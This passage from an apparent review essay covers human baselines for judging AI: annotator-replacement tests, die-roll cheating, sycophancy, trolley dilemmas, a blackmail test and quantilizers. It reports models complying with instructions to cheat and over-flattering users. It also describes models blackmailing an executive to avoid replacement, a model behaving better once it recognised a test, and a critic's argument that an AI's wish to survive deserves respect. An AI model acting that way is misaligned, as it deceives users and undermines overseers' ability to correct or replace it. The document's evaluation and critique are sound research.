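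The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt for that dataset. The higher figure is a little inflated because each model had up to five attempts on the same items. Five independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, would produce at least one false pass 23% of the time. These attempts were not independent, so the actual chance is probably lower, but a researcher who picks a prompt this way should confirm the result on new items.

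Whether an AI passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every text model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on judging how lonely the writer of a text was. People agreed closely on loneliness (α = 0.90), and replacing one of them with an AI lowered α to 0.69 or less with every prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

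One dataset, in which people sorted small photographs into ten categories, also had an answer key. People were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. On this task at least, the test picked out the accurate models without using the key.

Omar and colleagues also compared the three tests in simulations, where they knew the true labels and could make the AI more or less accurate than the people. With 200 items, the AltRA-Test accepted 98% of the more accurate AIs and about 1% of the less accurate ones. At the same rate of false passes, the other two tests accepted fewer of the more accurate AIs, especially when there were few items. The three people who devised the alternative annotator test are among the paper's six authors, so they were criticising their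 own earlier work as well as a competitor's. The team also designed the simulations, and independent researchers have yet to repeat the comparison.

Real data can show how often the tests disagree, but not which one is right. On the nine datasets where both could run, the AltRA-Test passed 44 of 94 models and the alternative annotator test passed 42, but they gave the same verdict only 72% of the time. Two unrelated tests with those pass rates would agree about half the time. DICES-350 is a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. On that dataset, the alternative annotator test passed nine of 11 models, the AltRA-Test four and the Statistical Turing Test two, so an evaluator who chose the test after seeing these results could report almost any conclusion.

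### Why the majority label always wins

Calderon and colleagues score each AI by its average ρ(AI) over all the raters, which is the probability that it agrees with the other raters at least as well as a randomly chosen rater does. They also prove (Theorem 1) that an AI gets a perfect score of 1 if it always gives the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the mean.

In this example, three people have labelled one comment yes, yes and no. The table shows the result for an AI that answers yes and for one that answers no.

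| Person left out | Remaining labels | Person's agreement | AI says yes | AI says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (yes) | yes, no | 1/2 | 1/2, tie | 1/2, tie |
| Second (yes) | yes, no | 1/2 | 1/2, tie | 1/2, tie |
| Third (no) | yes, yes | 0 | 1, win | 0, tie |

The AI that says yes never loses, so its score is 1. The same is true on any panel for an AI that gives the majority label. If the left-out person also gave that label, they tie. If the person gave another label, removing them takes a vote from that label but not from the majority label, so the AI wins.

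On this comment, the AI that says no also scores 1, because ties count in its favour. But it never wins, and it needs wins to push the person's lead, d, below zero. It would also lose to every person on a comment that all three had labelled yes. An AI that copied human variety, saying yes two thirds of the time and no the rest of the time, would win less often than one that always said yes.

For numerical ratings, the winning answer may be one that nobody gave. Suppose three people rate a summary 2, 3 and 7. An AI that gives the mean, 4, beats all of them:

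| Person left out | Person's squared errors | AI's squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 25 = 26 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 3 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 7 | 25 + 16 = 41 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The test therefore rewards agreement with the centre of the human answers and does not measure whether the AI's answers vary as people's do. The win rate in the economic games favoured the most common answer for a similar reason. Here, though, the AI has to find the majority answer separately for each item, which usually takes some skill.

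An AI can pass the test without any skill when nearly every item has the same label. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed with an advantage score of 0.87, while the other models scored about 0.45. An AI that gave every summary the top score without reading it would pass too. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

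The AltRA-Test favours the majority in the same way. Suppose three people answer yes, yes and no, and an AI that answers yes replaces one of them at random. A third of the time, it replaces the person who answered no, which makes the panel unanimous. In 49 of the 71 passes, the panels that included the AI agreed more than the all-human panels.

### One label or several points of view

Omar and colleagues reply that this is what most labelling projects need. A company training a spam filter needs one label per message and wants to remove the noise from individual raters' lapses. A non-inferiority test is the right choice for this purpose, because an equivalence test would reject an AI for being more reliable than the people it replaced.

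However, disagreement can be useful information about the item being rated, as when one rater in three finds a joke offensive. Organisations that use a replacement test usually want the AI to label all the remaining items, not just fill one seat on the panel, and Calderon and colleagues say that a pass justifies this. Every comment that would have received two yeses and a no then gets a single yes, so nobody who uses the labels can tell that people would have disagreed. Adding more copies of the AI would not help, because they would mostly agree with one another.

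An equivalence test gives some protection because it fails an AI that makes the panel too uniform. On DICES-350, Omar and colleagues also tried a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test. Gemma 3 12B passed this version but failed the original test, which could not rule out that the model had raised agreement by more than the margin. But α only measures how much raters disagree, not which comments they disagree about or why. An AI that made random mistakes could lower α by as much as a person with an unusual but consistent point of view.

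Equivalence is also harder to demonstrate. Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version of the AltRA-Test, which they tried on a simulated AI that was exactly as accurate as the people. The AI passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300, whereas about 100 items are often enough for the one-sided version.

If raters' backgrounds are known, an evaluator can run the test within each group, which would be fairer to an AI that follows a small group. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with a large group and a small one that judged items differently. When the large group dominated, an AI that followed the small group rarely passed, even if it was more accurate by that group's standards than the group's own members.

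They tried this on DICES-350 with 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models had passed on the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three all failed among the 22 Latinx raters. They failed narrowly, and any model is likely to fail at least one of 13 tests, so this is a reason to collect more labels from that group rather than proof of a problem. Gemma 3 12B was also the model that had failed for possibly agreeing too much, so checks for uniformity and for fairness between groups can give opposite results.

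For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, Calderon and colleagues suggest adjusting the scoring instead. An evaluator could give extra weight to comments that only one person flagged, or to raters from the groups that the comments target. Either change reduces the advantage an AI gets from following the majority, but the evaluator has to decide whose minority opinions deserve extra weight.

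### When people barely agree, or agree on a mistake

An AI can also pass because the people on the panel agree little more than they would by chance. Suppose an AI gives random labels in the same proportions as people do. In a panel of two people and the AI, two of the three pairs include the AI and agree only by chance, so α falls to a third of its value for people alone. If people's α is 0.2, it falls by 0.13, which is more than the AltRA-Test's margin of 0.08, so the AI fails. If people's α is 0.09, it falls by 0.06, which is within the margin of 0.09 for that case, so the AI passes.

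Omar and colleagues' simulations match this arithmetic. A random AI never passed when human α was above 0.1, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when α was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in at least 62% when α was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only if human α is at least 0.2, and include several datasets below this threshold only for completeness. On one of these, about how natural synthetic speech sounds, all seven audio models passed with their best prompts, but human α was 0.05, so we can learn little about the models from this result. Both of He and colleagues' datasets are also below the threshold, although the film ratings only just miss it.

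The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make an AI look good by comparing it with careless raters. This is easier when there are many possible labels, because careless raters then seldom match anyone and the AI often ties with them. They advise researchers to report how well the human raters agreed and, when agreement is low, to use more items and an allowance of no more than 0.1.

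High agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that their labels are correct either, because they can all be wrong. For example, all three raters might misread a quotation from a racist speech as the commenter's own opinion and mark the comment as abusive. An AI that makes the same mistake would agree with them perfectly, while one that recognises the quotation would disagree with all three and score worse than each of them in turn. A test that uses only the panel's labels can't show which AI is right.

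This is a concern for language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up common misunderstandings from it. Omar and colleagues simulated raters who tended to choose the same wrong label, and found that an AI more accurate than the raters was more likely to pass the AltRA-Test if it shared this tendency. The test accepted practically all of the more accurate AIs that shared it and rejected 9% of those that did not.

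An evaluator needs information from outside the panel to catch errors that its members share. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for projects with one trusted expert. The expert labels a sample of items, and the test checks whether the AI or the ordinary raters come closer to those labels. An AI that recognised the quotation would get credit for it if the expert had recognised it too.

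## Human baselines for dishonesty, flattery and moral choices

Most people already have a view of how an AI should behave when it could cheat or blackmail someone, unlike when it chooses how to share $100. The rate at which people cheat or blackmail only shows how often they fail to behave that way themselves. Some researchers still treat this human rate as a standard for the AI to meet, while others use it only to put the AI's rate in context.

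### Carrying out instructions to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how often people and language models cheat when asked to. They used the die-roll task, in which a person sees a die roll in private, reports the result, and earns one US cent for each point reported. Researchers have used the task in hundreds of studies, and cheating on it predicts real behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport.

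In the main comparison, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them. The agents were 975 other people and four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to their writers, about 75% of the instructions asked for honest reports, 10% for some cheating and 15% for full cheating.

Both people and models nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat fully, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%. A second experiment used a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people complied with about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

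The human agents earned money by following instructions, so they had a financial reason to cheat when told to. The models had no money at stake, so payment can't explain why the people cheated less. The gap also remained when the people and the models received each other's instructions.

Köbis and colleagues call the models' safeguards insufficient. They compare the models' cheating with the human rate, but they aim to stop it altogether rather than reduce it to the human level. The most effective method was to add a sentence explicitly prohibiting misreporting to the user's instructions. All four models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence of how current systems behave.

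Using the human rate as a pass mark would be lenient, because a model that cheated on a third of requests would be about as honest as the human agents. Testing only whether a model's behaviour falls within the human range would be even more lenient. If a third of people carry out an instruction to cheat, a model that always does so behaves like one person in three, so the test would not flag it.

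How often people cheat also depends on what they have to do to cheat. In an earlier experiment, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to hand the job to a computer program in one of three ways.

| How people controlled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
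| Chose a set of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In one experiment, 5% of people lied when they reported results themselves, but 85% turned a dial towards profit and let a program report falsely for them. Either figure could serve as the human cheating rate, so an AI that cheats half the time is far worse than people by the first and better by the second. Evaluators have to compare the AI with people in the same role, as Köbis and colleagues did when they compared models that follow instructions with people who follow instructions.

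### Telling people they are right

Flattery is harder to judge than cheating because agreeing with someone is often right. Researchers call excessive agreement or praise *sycophancy*, and they need a way to decide what counts as excessive.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used human advice as a baseline in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, either in top-voted Reddit replies or in professional advice columns. Another model judged whether each answer explicitly endorsed the user's actions. The human answers did so 39% of the time.

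When Cheng and colleagues published the work in *Science* in March 2026, they reported that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". According to The Decoder, a technology news site that reproduced the paper's chart, the models were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate. Since the human rate was 39%, the models endorsed users 77% to 94% of the time, and the average model did so more than twice as often as people. The "49%" could be misread as a relative increase, which would put the AI rate at only 58% (1.49 × 39%).

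These percentages leave out answers that neither endorsed nor rejected what the user had done. In the 2025 version, the typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. The figure of nearly nine in ten therefore covers only users whose actions the models clearly judged, not all users. The main finding still held when the researchers also counted implicit approval.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected only posts where the community's verdict was that the poster was in the wrong, which is why the human rate of siding with the poster is 0%. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. If 20% of readers had disagreed with each verdict (an invented figure), a randomly chosen reader would have sided with the poster 20% of the time. The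 models' rate would still be well above that, but the published comparison uses the community's verdict rather than the spread of human opinion.

The researchers write that they use the human answers to measure how common flattery is, not to define ideal behaviour, and that the answers probably reflect American norms. But they also describe the models as "over-endorsing" users' actions, which implies that the human verdict is correct. Reddit users may also be unusually blunt, since strangers lose nothing by criticising a poster. Friends giving advice in person would probably endorse more than 39% of actions.

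The paper's experiments provide evidence of harm that does not depend on the human baseline. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to repair the relationship was half a point lower. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher. Asking people which AI they prefer would therefore be a poor way to decide how much flattery is acceptable. Similarly, Köbis and colleagues found that people who could choose an agent by its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones.

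*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) finds that common measures of flattery also respond to *receptiveness*, meaning wording that shows a willingness to engage with another person's view. The paper compares top Reddit comments with answers from models including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Rewriting the human comments in a more receptive style, without changing their conclusions, made them score as more sycophantic. Part of the gap between models and people on these measures may therefore come from how receptive their wording is. Counting explicit endorsements should be less sensitive to tone.

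A model's sycophancy can also depend on how people access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with matched prompts, using both the ordinary chat page and the programming interface that developers use. Evaluators usually test models through the programming interface, so their comparisons with people may not apply to the chat page.

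One of that paper's measures needs no human baseline. The researchers gave each model two versions of the same conflict, one from each party's point of view, and checked whether it sided with whoever was telling the story. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong is inconsistent, no matter how often people do the same.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also uses a fixed standard, an even balance of considerations for and against the user's position. It counted the considerations given by 102 models from 17 companies. All of them gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Human advisers might not meet this standard either.

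Anthropic uses an automated audit to score its models for flattery from 1 (least) to 10 (most). *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports averages of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5. This is a slight improvement, but the scores don't show whether either model flatters more than a person would.

### Sacrificing one life to save others

In the best-known version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In *Human Realignment* (2025), Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas of this kind and asked whether they would intervene. The human answers came from experiments that John Mikhail published in 2002 and from neal.fun, a website where visitors answer a series of absurd trolley problems.

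On average, people intervened 52% of the time and the models 64%. The researchers also tried instructions based on three principles. One forbade weighing lives against each other, another allowed the model to balance human dignity against the number of lives saved, and the third told it to save as many lives as possible. The table shows how often each model intervened. (The GPT-3.5 figures are calculated from the published averages.)

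| Model | No principle | Never weigh lives | Balance | Save the most lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 14% | 11% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 70% | 89% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 13% | 73% | 82% |

GPT-3.5 had almost the same average as people, but it refused to decide in 24% of cases, which the researchers counted as decisions not to intervene. The three models also differed widely on some dilemmas. In one, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for their organs, which many people consider unjustifiable. When given no guiding principle, GPT-4 consistently chose to kill the healthy person, while o3-mini refrained 72% of the time and GPT-3.5 93%.

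The paper reports an extremely statistically significant difference between the human and model averages, but its test overstates the amount of human data. The degrees of freedom (40,994) show that it counted a human percentage once for each of the 20,498 model answers, although there were only 41 dilemmas. The weak relationship between the models' choices and people's across dilemmas is better evidence of a mismatch. When people were ten percentage points more likely to intervene in one dilemma than in another, the models were only about three points more likely to.

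Engel and colleagues come closer than Köbis or Cheng to treating the human answers as a standard. They worry that judges who rely on a model could import values that the public does not share. However, visitors to a website of absurd dilemmas are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The researchers also accept that the law may depart from popular opinion if a democratic legislature decides it should. German constitutional law, for example, forbids the state to weigh lives against each other. A model that matched the human average would violate that principle in about half of its answers.

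Researchers tested whether models would follow a stated principle. o3-mini followed the instruction never to weigh lives, but the same instruction barely changed GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 intervened more often when told to balance dignity against lives saved than when given no principle.

The 2026 version of the paper, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, adds four models from other companies. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions, and Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured saving the greater number. Claude may still be some way from people, even though it was the closest of the four. It may also have scored well partly because it had read about trolley problems. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human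 Psychology*, models matched people much better on published scenarios than on reworded ones.

Everyday dilemmas are less likely to have a well-known answer. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real ones, each with a distribution of human judgements that served as the target for the models. The models matched it only where people largely agreed. If a test includes many dilemmas of that kind, a model can therefore have a good average score even if it misrepresents opinion on every divisive one.

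Small changes to a dilemma can also affect people and models differently. *Between Rules and Reality* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) varied the consequences, emotions and relationships in a set of dilemmas and gave them to 22 models and a human sample. Nearly all the models became more willing to break a moral rule, but the changes that most affected them were not the ones that most affected people. An evaluator who tests only one version of each dilemma would miss this difference.

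### Blackmail by an AI facing replacement

In 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether models would resort to blackmail. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled email at a fictional company and had instructions to serve American interests. The model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had opposing goals, and that the same executive was having an affair.

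Anthropic deliberately closed off the alternatives to blackmail by including emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the rest of the leadership couldn't be reached, and that the executive's likely successors held the same views. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15. No model misbehaved when the scenario included neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. Anthropic applies a fixed standard, under which any blackmail is a failure.

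In later runs of the scenario, the newer models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 blackmailed the executive 0% to 1% of the time, even when told that no human would review their actions. Other newer models did not improve, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (95%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (99%). The low rates may overstate the improvement, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the scenario as a test, and in one of Anthropic's earlier experiments Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test.

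All of these rates are for models, so they can't establish whether many people would do the same in Alex's position. A fair human comparison would be difficult to arrange.

A human baseline would need similar stakes, and the nearest human equivalent of a model being replaced is probably losing a job. Someone who signs up for a one-hour study has no job to lose, so researchers might have to employ people for a few weeks and then threaten to end their contracts. Even then the match would be rough, because nobody knows whether a model has anything at stake.

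People would also need the same information and limited options. They should have a working inbox and no list of choices, because a list that includes blackmail would suggest it to people who might not have thought of it. The researchers would have to record what people did rather than ask what they would do, since few people would admit in a questionnaire that they might blackmail their boss.

Finally, people and models should be equally sure that the situation is real. Participants may play the villain for fun if they know that the company is fictional. If they believe it is real, they may commit what they think is a crime, which an ethics committee would be reluctant to allow.

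### How many people it takes to measure a rare act

The human rate of 25% to 40% in the cheating tasks is easy to measure, but it is a lenient baseline because an AI can cheat often without being worse than people. Blackmail is presumably much rarer among people, so its baseline would be far stricter, but samples of the usual size are too small to measure such a low rate.

As an illustration, suppose 300 people go through the scenario and none of them commits blackmail. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is

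(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but they can't tell whether it is one in 200 or one in a million. Dividing 3 by the number of people is a quick way to find this upper limit.

| People tested, with no cases | Upper limit for the true rate | Chance of seeing no cases if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
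| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Estimating a rate takes more people than setting an upper limit. If 1% of people would commit blackmail, researchers would need about 1,500 participants to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. If the true rate were 0.1%, they would need about 15,000 for the same relative precision, which is a margin of 0.05 percentage points.

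If a study tests too few people, a dangerous model can look no worse than a human. Suppose a model commits blackmail in five of 1,000 runs and none of the 300 people do. If the model and people had the same underlying rate, all five cases would come from the model about 27% of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant. But the true human rate could be one in 10,000, and the model's observed rate would then be 50 times as high.

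The same limits apply to the models. A model that never blackmails anyone in 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to 3%. But an evaluator can run a model thousands more times at little cost, while each new human result requires another person who has not seen the scenario.

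## Whether humanlike behaviour is the right target for alignment

*Alignment* means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. A developer could try to do this by making the system behave as people do, so that its answers stay within the range of human answers or match their distribution. Human behaviour would then be both the goal of training and the standard for judging the result.

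### Why a developer might want a humanlike AI

People have a lifetime of practice at predicting one another. A manager who gives an employee a vague instruction can usually guess how the employee might misread it and what to check afterwards. If an AI made the same kinds of mistakes, the manager could supervise it in the same way. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) make a similar point in *HAL*, that people find the norms of conversation hard to put into words but easily notice when someone breaks them.

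Many institutions also rely on people behaving in familiar ways. A company that audits one expense claim in 20 assumes that most employees are honest and that the rest fear getting caught. An AI without that fear could submit false claims in patterns the auditors have never seen.

Another argument is that reasonable people hold different values, and a developer who trains an AI to give one answer imposes that answer on everyone who uses it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values. They object that the usual training method, which rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer, fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. They call a model *distributionally pluralistic* if its distribution of answers matches that of a chosen population.

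A developer who uses a human standard also doesn't have to settle what is right. Philosophers still argue about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, but a researcher can survey 1,000 people in an afternoon about what they would do.

These are good reasons to care about human behaviour, but disagreement among people can also justify other kinds of AI. Suppose someone asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, and 60% of people would say yes. A distributionally pluralistic AI would say yes to a random 60% of the users who ask and no to the rest. Sorensen and colleagues describe two alternatives. An *Overton pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers at once, so every user would read the case for both choices. (The "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from a perspective that someone specifies,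 such as a religious tradition.

Both seem better for advice than a random draw. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations and piloting surveys, and they warn that such a model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. They also leave open whose distribution a general chatbot should match.

Researchers still use all three categories. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several reasonable views. But an AI that has to act can't always present the options. For example, an AI dividing $100 between two people has to choose one division.

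### Cruelty and fraud in the human range

People lie, cheat and bully, and some of this is common enough to fall well inside the human range. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people who were instructed to cheat fully did so a quarter or more of the time.

An AI can also fall outside the human range by behaving unusually well. Suppose employees each make 20 mistakes, and the middle 95% report between 2 and 15. An AI that reports all 20 of its mistakes fails, while one that reports 2 and hides 18 passes.

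A supporter of the humanlike target could reply that evaluators should choose better people for the baseline, or remove unacceptable answers before comparing. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something like the second, a window of reasonable answers that would keep a distributionally pluralistic model from repeating harmful ones. Either remedy helps, but it requires a fixed standard for deciding which people or answers to include.

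Many people who cheat would still say that cheating is wrong, so an evaluator could ask people how an AI *should* behave instead of recording how they behave themselves. This keeps some of the appeal of a human standard and is much stricter about misconduct. The standard needn't be a complete theory of ethics, because people agree about fraud and cruelty far more than about politics. However, a majority can still approve of something that violates a minority's rights.

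### One AI in place of many people

As Mei and colleagues noted, a chatbot's habits affect far more people than one person's do. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people would keep all the money in the dictator game. An AI that always keeps it behaves like one person in 20, and it passes a middle-95% rule because $0 is at the lower edge of the range. If the AI takes over 40% of all such decisions, the share of strangers who get nothing rises from 5% to

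0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 5% = 43%

Nobody in the population has become more selfish. The increase comes entirely from repeating one person's habit in 40% of the decisions.

Choosing the habit fairly would not remove the risk. Suppose a developer picks one person at random, who always makes the same choice, and builds an AI that copies that person in 1,000 decisions. On average, 50 strangers would get nothing, the same as if 1,000 different people had decided. But with different people the number would usually be between 36 and 64, while with the AI it would be either zero or 1,000. Sorensen and colleagues cite research that found a similar fairness problem when many decision-makers relied on the same algorithm.

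Matching the human distribution avoids the jump to 43%, because an AI that keeps the money 5% of the time leaves the overall share at 5%. But the developer would be deliberately building a system that leaves one stranger in 20 with nothing, when it could have built one that never does. Scale can also help, because a developer who finds a harmful behaviour in one AI can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with 1,000 people.

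### Different powers and temptations

If a person and an AI are equally willing to misuse private information in an experiment, the AI may still do far more harm at work. A volunteer in an experiment might only divide a small sum of money, while an AI agent at work might have access to every inbox in a company and be able to read them all in minutes. The AI also lacks some of the things that restrain people, such as fear of prison.

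Evaluators can reduce, but not eliminate, the mismatch between people's situations and an AI's by putting people in the AI's role. Nobody knows how a person would behave after being copied 10,000 times, so in some of the situations that matter most, there is no human behaviour to match.

These differences came up in an online argument about Anthropic's blackmail test. One critic wrote that "many sane humans would do the same". The critic argued that the researchers had designed the scenario to make blackmail as appealing as possible, and that most ethical theories would support it there. On this view, calling the result misalignment was like putting a model in a trolley problem and accusing it of murder for diverting the trolley.

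Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers, agreed that many people would resort to blackmail, but only to protect themselves. He called self-preservation "obviously fine in humans" but "very scary in AIs", and noted that models blackmailed even when their replacement would not have had conflicting goals. Anthropic had worked hard to train its models not to act this way, even in unrealistic scenarios, so the blackmail in the test was a failure of that training.

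The critic judged the model by what a person would do, while Hubinger judged it by what its developer wanted. Hubinger's objection would stand even if every human would commit blackmail in that position. The critic's claim about humans is also untested.

The participants also disagreed about what a developer should want. One argued that current models should never work against their users, since they can always refuse a task instead. Another replied that a model may answer to several parties at once, including the person chatting with it, the business that wrote its instructions and the company that owns it. Obeying one of them can mean deceiving another, and refusing can also hurt someone.

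Another critic argued more directly for a humanlike AI. People generally want those they value to live and to want to live, the critic said, and an AI whose wish to survive is respected might respect people's wish to survive. The critic added that training a model to behave in ways a humanlike character would adopt only as part of a secret plan might damage the decent character it already has.

But the same critic also rewrote the scenario to resemble an ordinary change of software supplier, with worrying results. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in one of 30 runs, but it accepted its replacement without resistance in only about half. Changing an instruction that told the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals made a large difference. A wish to survive is safe only if the AI's other values are good, and developers can't yet verify that they are, which favours Hubinger's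 position for now.

### Human errors of reasoning

People also reason badly in predictable ways, and an AI that copied their errors would be less useful. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 16 questions that psychologists designed to reveal such errors. Six questions were about preferences, such as how much risk to take, and ten were about beliefs, such as how likely an event is. Each model answered every question 100 times.

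One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final outcomes, which are $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second. The belief questions cover errors such as the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a coin to land tails because it has just landed heads several times.

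The table shows how many questions each of the four main models answered in a humanlike or a rational way more than half the time.

| Model | Humanlike on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older and smaller models were generally less humanlike on preferences and less rational on beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older model, answered only two of the ten belief questions correctly. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models to share people's preferences, while more data and computing power help them judge probabilities. All 12 models are now old, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones.

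Bini and colleagues count an answer as humanlike only if it is the irrational answer that most people give. But some people answer rationally, so a model that got every belief question right might still fall within the human range.

The results suggest treating the two kinds of question differently. An AI that gives financial advice should respect a client's wish to avoid risk, because there is no correct amount of risk to want. If the client's choice changes with the wording of the question, the AI should point that out instead of making the same mistake. An AI that believes a coin is due to land tails helps hardly anyone except researchers who want to simulate people. Instructions alone may not remove such errors. When Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor, the models' answers became only modestly more rational.

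### Training a model to seem human

If a developer trains a model to pass a test of humanlikeness, a pass may show only that the training worked. Hasan and colleagues have shown how to train a model this way for conversation. They had GPT-5 list the differences between the human and AI sides of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. They then condensed the list to 16 traits and weighted each by how well it separated people from AIs. Brief, casual replies received by far the largest positive weight, followed by small typing errors and lowercase text.

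Hasan and colleagues used the weighted sum to score 12,600 generated conversations set in medical appointments for humanlikeness, then trained seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They then asked 69 people to play a doctor, chat with two AI patients at a time and decide which seemed more human. The trained version of Qwen2.5 14B won 62% of its comparisons, the original 54% and GPT-4o mini 34%. The gain over the original is modest, and each figure comes from only about 200 comparisons.

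This training rewarded a style of writing. None of the 16 traits concerned fairness or keeping promises, so a model could learn to write like a person and still treat people in ways no person would. That would undermine the argument from predictability, because users who mistake an AI for a person will expect it to behave like one in other respects. Hasan and colleagues also warn that others could use their method for impersonation and manipulation.

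A developer could do much the same with the economic games by training a model until its gifts matched people's, since the human results are public.

There is nothing wrong with training an AI to behave well, since people learn good behaviour too. But the behaviour has to carry over to new situations, and an evaluator can check this by keeping some tasks secret.

### Quantilizers

Staying within the human range is a loose way to keep an AI close to human behaviour. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Taylor was concerned with AIs that maximise a score. If the score leaves out something important, the AI may find a harmful action that scores very well, such as making money on the stock market in a way that crashes it.

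Taylor's alternative is a *quantilizer*, which works as follows:

1. Estimate how likely a person would be to take each possible action.
2. Rank the actions by the score they are expected to achieve.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of human behaviour.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to how often people choose them.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates people. With q = 0.01, it picks at random from the highest-scoring 1% of human actions. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action any person would take.

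The remaining actions originally had a total probability of q, and their probabilities must now add up to 1. Each therefore becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

where D(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer does. Now let h(a) be the harm that an action causes, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

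Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

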